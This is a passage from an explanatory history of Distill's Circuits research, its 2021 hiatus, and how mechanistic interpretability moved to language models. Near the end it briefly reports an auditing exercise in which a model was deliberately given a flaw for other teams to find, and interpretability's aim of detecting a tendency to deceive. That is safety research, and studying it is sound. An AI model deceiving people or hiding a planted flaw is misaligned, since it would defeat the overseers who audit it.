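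Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, challenge that form too. Cammarata is one of the co-authors. They argue that there is really one curve feature, whose value is an angle, and that both the neurons and Gorton's features chop it into pieces. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature is a block of several directions, and an input activates whole blocks. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve turns through an angle θ, the block's output traces a closed loop, which they broke down into waves:

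m(θ) = Σ_ω (A_ω cos ωθ + B_ω sin ωθ).

The first wave (ω = 1) repeats after a full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. The second repeats after half a turn and accounts for 18%, and the third repeats after a third of a turn and accounts for 12%. The second wave may explain a finding reported earlier in the thread, that some families of curve-detecting neurons respond the same way to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

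The result could follow from the method. Fel and colleagues allowed the block 16 dimensions, which makes it less surprising that one block covers every angle. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has only single directions, so it has to use several. They have broader evidence from DINOv3, a recent vision model, where blocks of two to four directions describe the activations in fewer bits than single directions do. But their InceptionV1 experiment measures how the activations are arranged, not how the later layers use them, and the weights that Cammarata and colleagues examined in 2021 connect individual neurons.

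Nobody has overturned the 2020 finding that some neurons respond to curves, but the thread's claim that "features correspond to directions" now looks too simple for properties that vary continuously, such as an angle.

### How tidy are the circuits?

Curve detectors, which are part of the best-understood circuit in InceptionV1, may also be easier to isolate than most features. Many of the network's layers consist of parallel branches with windows of different sizes, and in 2021 Chelsea Voss and colleagues reported in the thread that the curve detectors in the layer mixed3b are concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 windows. Gorton at first assumed that most features are confined to one branch, and trained a separate autoencoder on each branch studied. A later autoencoder, trained on the whole of mixed3b, showed that many features are spread across branches. The most concentrated feature had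 about 80% of its positive weights in the 5 × 5 branch, and the features concentrated there tended to be curve detectors.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) looked for the same kind of order in layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that keep only the 32 most active features for each input. In mixed4b, the 5 × 5 branch was prominent in features for animals in particular poses, such as facing left or right. Two of these features fed into a more general animal feature in mixed4c, which led to features for dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d. Left and right also merge in the dog-head circuit of 2020. However, only around 40% of the mixed4c animal feature's weight was in the 5 × 5 branch, and Bozoukov chose examples to illustrate a trend without cataloguing each layer's features. The study makes it more plausible that the later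 layers contain readable circuits, but it falls far short of the standard of the curve work.

Researchers have also followed the suggestion of training networks that are easier to understand from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. The circuits for simple tasks are then fairly easy to follow, but the models are somewhat less capable, and it remains difficult to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

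### High-low frequency detectors, in networks and in mice

Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and had found a few early features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. The team planned a third article on curves that would compare models, but it never appeared in the thread.

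High-low frequency detectors were a less obvious example, and nobody on the team had expected to find them. Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies, so fur or small print has a high frequency and a blurred background a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a that respond when one side of the image patch they cover contains fine detail and the other does not, as often happens at the edge of an object in focus. Each takes input from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. On the side where the detector responds to fine detail, the first group excites it and the second inhibits it, and on the other side the roles are reversed. The next layer uses the result mainly to find the boundaries of objects.

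The team found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In three networks other than InceptionV1, they also recovered the two-part construction from the weights. This is better evidence than similar-looking pictures because it suggests that the circuit recurs along with the feature. But all of these are convolutional networks trained on photographs, so the results are a narrow test of a claim about models and tasks in general.

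A more ambitious test is whether the same features occur in brains. Some neuroscientists had told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate, and the essay called a successful prediction of this kind "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they then generated 20 images that differed as much as possible but kept at least 85% of the highest predicted response, a method similar to one used in Distill for artificial neurons. When they showed these images to the same mice the next day, the neurons responded on average at 75%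 of the level that their single best image produced.

For many neurons, the images had one part that had to contain a fixed pattern and another that could contain any piece of a certain texture. In about 77% of the 1,200 neurons sampled for this analysis, the part with the movable texture had the higher preferred frequency. The team also gave the predictive network pictures in which stripes replaced an object and its background. Nearly all the model neurons responded most strongly to a picture with a boundary, and for 39% the most effective boundary was one where only the frequency changed.

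Ding and colleagues write that this property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision. They make the comparison in their discussion and did not test it directly, for example by showing the mice the patterns used in the Distill article. The match is also imperfect, because the mouse neurons are defined by having one part that tolerates shifts and another that does not, and the difference in frequency is only a strong tendency. The idea was not wholly new to everyone involved, since Sophia Sanborn, a co-author, had discussed links to neuroscience with the *Zoom In* team. But the search did not assume that such neurons existed, which makes the resemblance harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. It is good evidence that some early visual features recur well beyond InceptionV1. Neither the mouse experiment nor the comparison of early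 layers provides evidence on whether features like the dog-head detectors also recur.

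## Why did Distill stop, and how did it shape mechanistic interpretability?

By the summer of 2018, a single Distill article could take 20 to 80 hours of an editor's time, on top of the editor's normal job as a researcher. The editors had chosen to help authors this much because most researchers lacked the design skills the articles needed. In Distill's August 2018 update, they admitted they were far over capacity and that some authors had suffered slow, indecisive reviews. They also described "paralyzing dual roles", in which an editor worked closely with an author and then had to decide whether to reject the article.

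As a result, the editors changed the rules. According to Distill's submission page, the 2018 revision dropped the mentoring policy and added a procedure for choosing acting editors, whom the editors had previously found through the steering committee. They also hoped to recruit more colleagues, which would have spread the work and made conflicts of interest rarer, and eventually to cover other disciplines, but Distill was still a machine learning journal when it stopped three years later.

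### The notice of July 2021

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that "may be extended indefinitely". Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the notice and were unusually frank about what had gone wrong.

Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors thought the journal's structure was partly to blame. They couldn't keep up the standard they had set themselves on early articles, which often took them 50 hours or more each, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. As the exhausted editors gave less help, reviews became slower and more like those of a typical journal, and the editors were no longer sure the process was worth the authors' time.

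Mentoring had also turned out to be a bad fit for a journal. The editors had to help whoever submitted an article, often too late to change its foundations. Sometimes they helped so much that authors offered them co-authorship. The editors thought this would be a fair reward, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. Even if someone else decided whether to publish it, publication would add another article by a Distill editor, and critics such as Kent Anderson already thought there were too many.

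The editors had held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value, because they didn't want to look corrupt. They defended the ones they did publish by saying that few people were interested in this kind of work, that each article had taken immense effort, and that they suspected there were many happy but silent readers for every critic. That is a reasonable defence of the articles, but it doesn't address Anderson's question about who controlled the journal. The editors partly conceded the point, writing that a structure that makes a public good look corrupt might not be a good structure.

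The most fundamental reason Distill stopped was that its editors no longer believed such a journal could win academic credit for unusual work. After four years, they thought that open-minded institutions would respect a good article wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would not change their minds because a journal had published it. The real limit on the number of such articles was the effort they took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required. The editors offered no data on hiring or promotion, so these judgments rest on their experience.

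Distill's editors expected self-publication to take over for most papers, as it already had in many areas of physics, where researchers post their work on the arXiv website without waiting for a journal. David Ha and colleagues had shown how to self-publish interactive articles, using Distill's free template to give each one its own website. A separate site also gives authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish. The editors accepted that peer review can catch errors and help junior researchers, but doubted that journals were the best way to provide it. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on important and controversial papers. For the rest, they thought authors often got faster and more useful comments by asking colleagues, though this works best for people who already know the right ones.

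The editors considered handing Distill over to someone else but decided against it. They wrote that much of its value lay in showing a "weird and idiosyncratic vision", which they preferred to preserve rather than dilute. They also stopped partly because they worried that Distill was discouraging others from starting something better.

Articles already under review could still appear. The last issue listed in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* is from September 2021, when the journal published two introductions to graph neural networks, which process data made of linked points. In November 2026, Distill's front page described it as a journal "which operated 2016-2021" but still advertised $10,000 prizes. The articles remain online, and the Internet Archive holds copies.

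### A name for the research

Research on the internals of neural networks continued elsewhere under the name Olah had given it, "mechanistic interpretability." Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the first public use of the term to the Circuits thread. Olah has confirmed that the aim was to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. Saliency methods dominated interpretability research on images at the time, but several studies had cast doubt on their reliability. Olah and his colleagues wanted to explain how the weights produce the answer, which highlighting pixels cannot do.

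Olah left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to found the AI company Anthropic. Amodei recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that they made interpretability central to the company's direction and applied it to language models. Anthropic published the results on its own website as the Transformer Circuits thread. In the thread's feed, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company lists the original Distill thread as the first entry and says that its work "builds heavily" on it. Shan Carter later joined the team, and by April 2024 both of Distill's founders had co-written a recruitment notice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

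### Taking circuits to language models

The thread's first major paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), aimed to do for language models what the Distill team had tried to do for InceptionV1. It also gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, comparing it to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

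A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most such models are transformers, which hold a list of numbers xᵢ for each position i in the text. Each layer adds its output to these lists. Some layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The output of a head at position i is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The head computes these shares from the scores xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ. The matrices W_Q and W_K therefore determine which positions the head attends to, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them.

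The Distill team's way of reading weights, neuron by neuron, doesn't work for the lists xᵢ, because someone could rotate them, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual numbers therefore need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues got around this by multiplying matrices together until both ends of the calculation were tokens. For a model with a single layer of attention heads and nothing else, the scores for the next token are

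W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σⱼ A_h[i, j] M_h tⱼ, with M_h = W_U W_O W_V W_E for head h.

W_E converts a token t into numbers, and W_U converts numbers into a score for every possible next token. The first term depends only on the current token and captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Each M_h is a table of how an earlier token affects the score of every possible next token.

With two layers, heads can work together. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", one head has already marked each token with the token before it. A second head, called an induction head, finds the token marked with "cat", which is "sat", and raises the score for "sat" as the next token. This works for any repeated pattern, including ones that never occurred in training. But the models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, a large language model of the time. They also lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that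 hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which the team had struggled to understand.

The team also kept some of Distill's publishing habits. The thread's articles sometimes include comments and replications by other researchers. The team also added a long correction to the framework paper, explaining that a software bug had spoiled one diagram and that the heads in the two-layer model interacted more than they had thought.

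*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined whether these heads matter in full-sized models. Language models predict later tokens better than earlier ones because they have more context. The team measured this improvement in 34 models throughout training by comparing errors at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, most of the improvement appeared abruptly, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as the induction heads. When the team altered the models so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. The team also disabled individual heads in more than 50,000 tests.

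The argument combined six kinds of evidence, much as Distill's work on curve detectors had combined several. The team rated the evidence as strong and causal for small models without ordinary neurons. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement was mainly correlational.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The team suspected that superposition, the Circuits thread's explanation for a few puzzling neurons in InceptionV1, was also why the neurons of language models had defeated them in 2021. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show it directly. Each network squeezes n features x into a smaller number of dimensions and tries to recover them:

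h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

If Wᵢ is the direction that the network assigns to feature i, its recovered value is

x′ᵢ = max(0, Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ).

The terms with j ≠ i are interference from other features. If bᵢ is slightly negative, small interference falls below zero, and the network discards it. When all the features were usually active, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important and ignored the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. Without the max(0, ·) step, this never happened. Elhage and colleagues had chosen the features themselves, so they knew the network was storing more features than it had dimensions, but they were much less sure what this implied for real networks.

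The next step was to recover the features from a real model. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* did this for a one-layer transformer, using a sparse autoencoder. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Amodei put the total for that model at over 30 million features, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. One of the features was for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, which a list of texts that activate it could not establish.

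The sparse autoencoder was an existing technique from signal processing, not a Distill invention, and other researchers applied it to language models at about the same time. The Circuits thread described the problem and gave a rough idea of the solution.

In March 2025 the team returned to circuits, this time connecting features instead of neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, which Carter and Olah co-wrote, described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Distill's 2018 article on the building blocks of interpretability had similarly traced a floppy ear back to simpler patterns. However, the new method follows a model's response to a single prompt, whereas Distill's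 account of curve detection was meant to hold for any image. In 2025 Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and probably had millions left to find.

### Self-publication and a split over aims in 2026

Anthropic's team still publishes on its own website. In May 2026 it released HeadVis, an interactive tool for examining attention heads that is similar in spirit to Distill's diagrams. In July it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a small set of representations in Claude that the model can report on and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this split to the difference between thoughts people can describe and brain activity they are unaware of.

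Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. According to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the paper. The commentary resembles Distill's 2019 debate on adversarial examples, except that Anthropic chose the commentators for its own paper.

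Researchers have come to disagree about what the field should try to do. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a forum post for newcomers to AI safety, explains that "mechanistic interpretability" originally meant reverse engineering a network. The term now covers almost any use of a model's weights or activations to understand its behaviour, a definition the post takes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind. People now call the original aim "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One commenter on the post found the wider usage perverse and wanted to keep the term for the study of mechanisms, giving Olah's curve detectors as an example.

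In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues treat ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as separate research orientations. Ambitious work aims at a complete understanding of the mechanism, while pragmatic work aims at safety measures that researchers can test on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. An exercise that Amodei describes supports the pragmatic approach. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools, although nobody had a full account of the model. But those teams knew there was something to find. Amodei eventually hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. Ruling out such problems in an unfamiliar model probably requires a much more complete understanding.

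### How much was new?

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the circuits approach "crucial and novel" within computer vision. In language research, they argue, it continued an existing field, where researchers had been studying individual neurons and attention heads for years. Their workshop, BlackBoxNLP, began in 2018, and by 2020 a major language conference had an interpretability track. From 2023 some of these researchers complained publicly that newcomers were reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. In another case, two groups used activation patching in 2020, replacing some of a model's activations and observing the effect, but a popular guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper.

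The complaint applies less to the 2021 framework paper, which discussed earlier studies of attention heads at length and said most of its mathematical observations were not new. The larger problem was probably where the new community published. Until mid-2023 most of its work appeared on blogs and forums that many language researchers didn't read, and some members opposed formal publication for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Distill's editors had expected self-publication to bring faster and better feedback, but here it also meant that the people most likely to recognise an old idea often didn't see the work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025) think the dispute eventually led both communities to re-examine and combine their methods.

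Publishing outside journals also makes the field's size hard to measure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched an academic database for publications from 2024 and found only 23 for mechanistic interpretability together with machine learning, compared with 960 for interpretable machine learning. They warn that such searches miss blogs, forums and papers that don't use the term. Although they are critical, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular.

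Even in computer vision, researchers had done related work before Distill. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published pictures of what the layers of an image network detect, from edges to more complex patterns. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), other researchers had reported neurons with several meanings by 2016. Barez and colleagues trace the history further back, to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues were discussing how networks spread a concept over many units, and to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman analysed the internal states of a small language network. Sparse autoencoders draw on 1990s research into describing signals with a few active elements.

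Barez and colleagues nevertheless write that Distill's feature visualization articles and the Circuits research "laid the foundation" of modern mechanistic interpretability. Saphra co-wrote the survey, so it isn't a fully independent check on the 2024 account. But her involvement makes the credit to Distill more persuasive, because she had helped to document the case against the field's claims to novelty.
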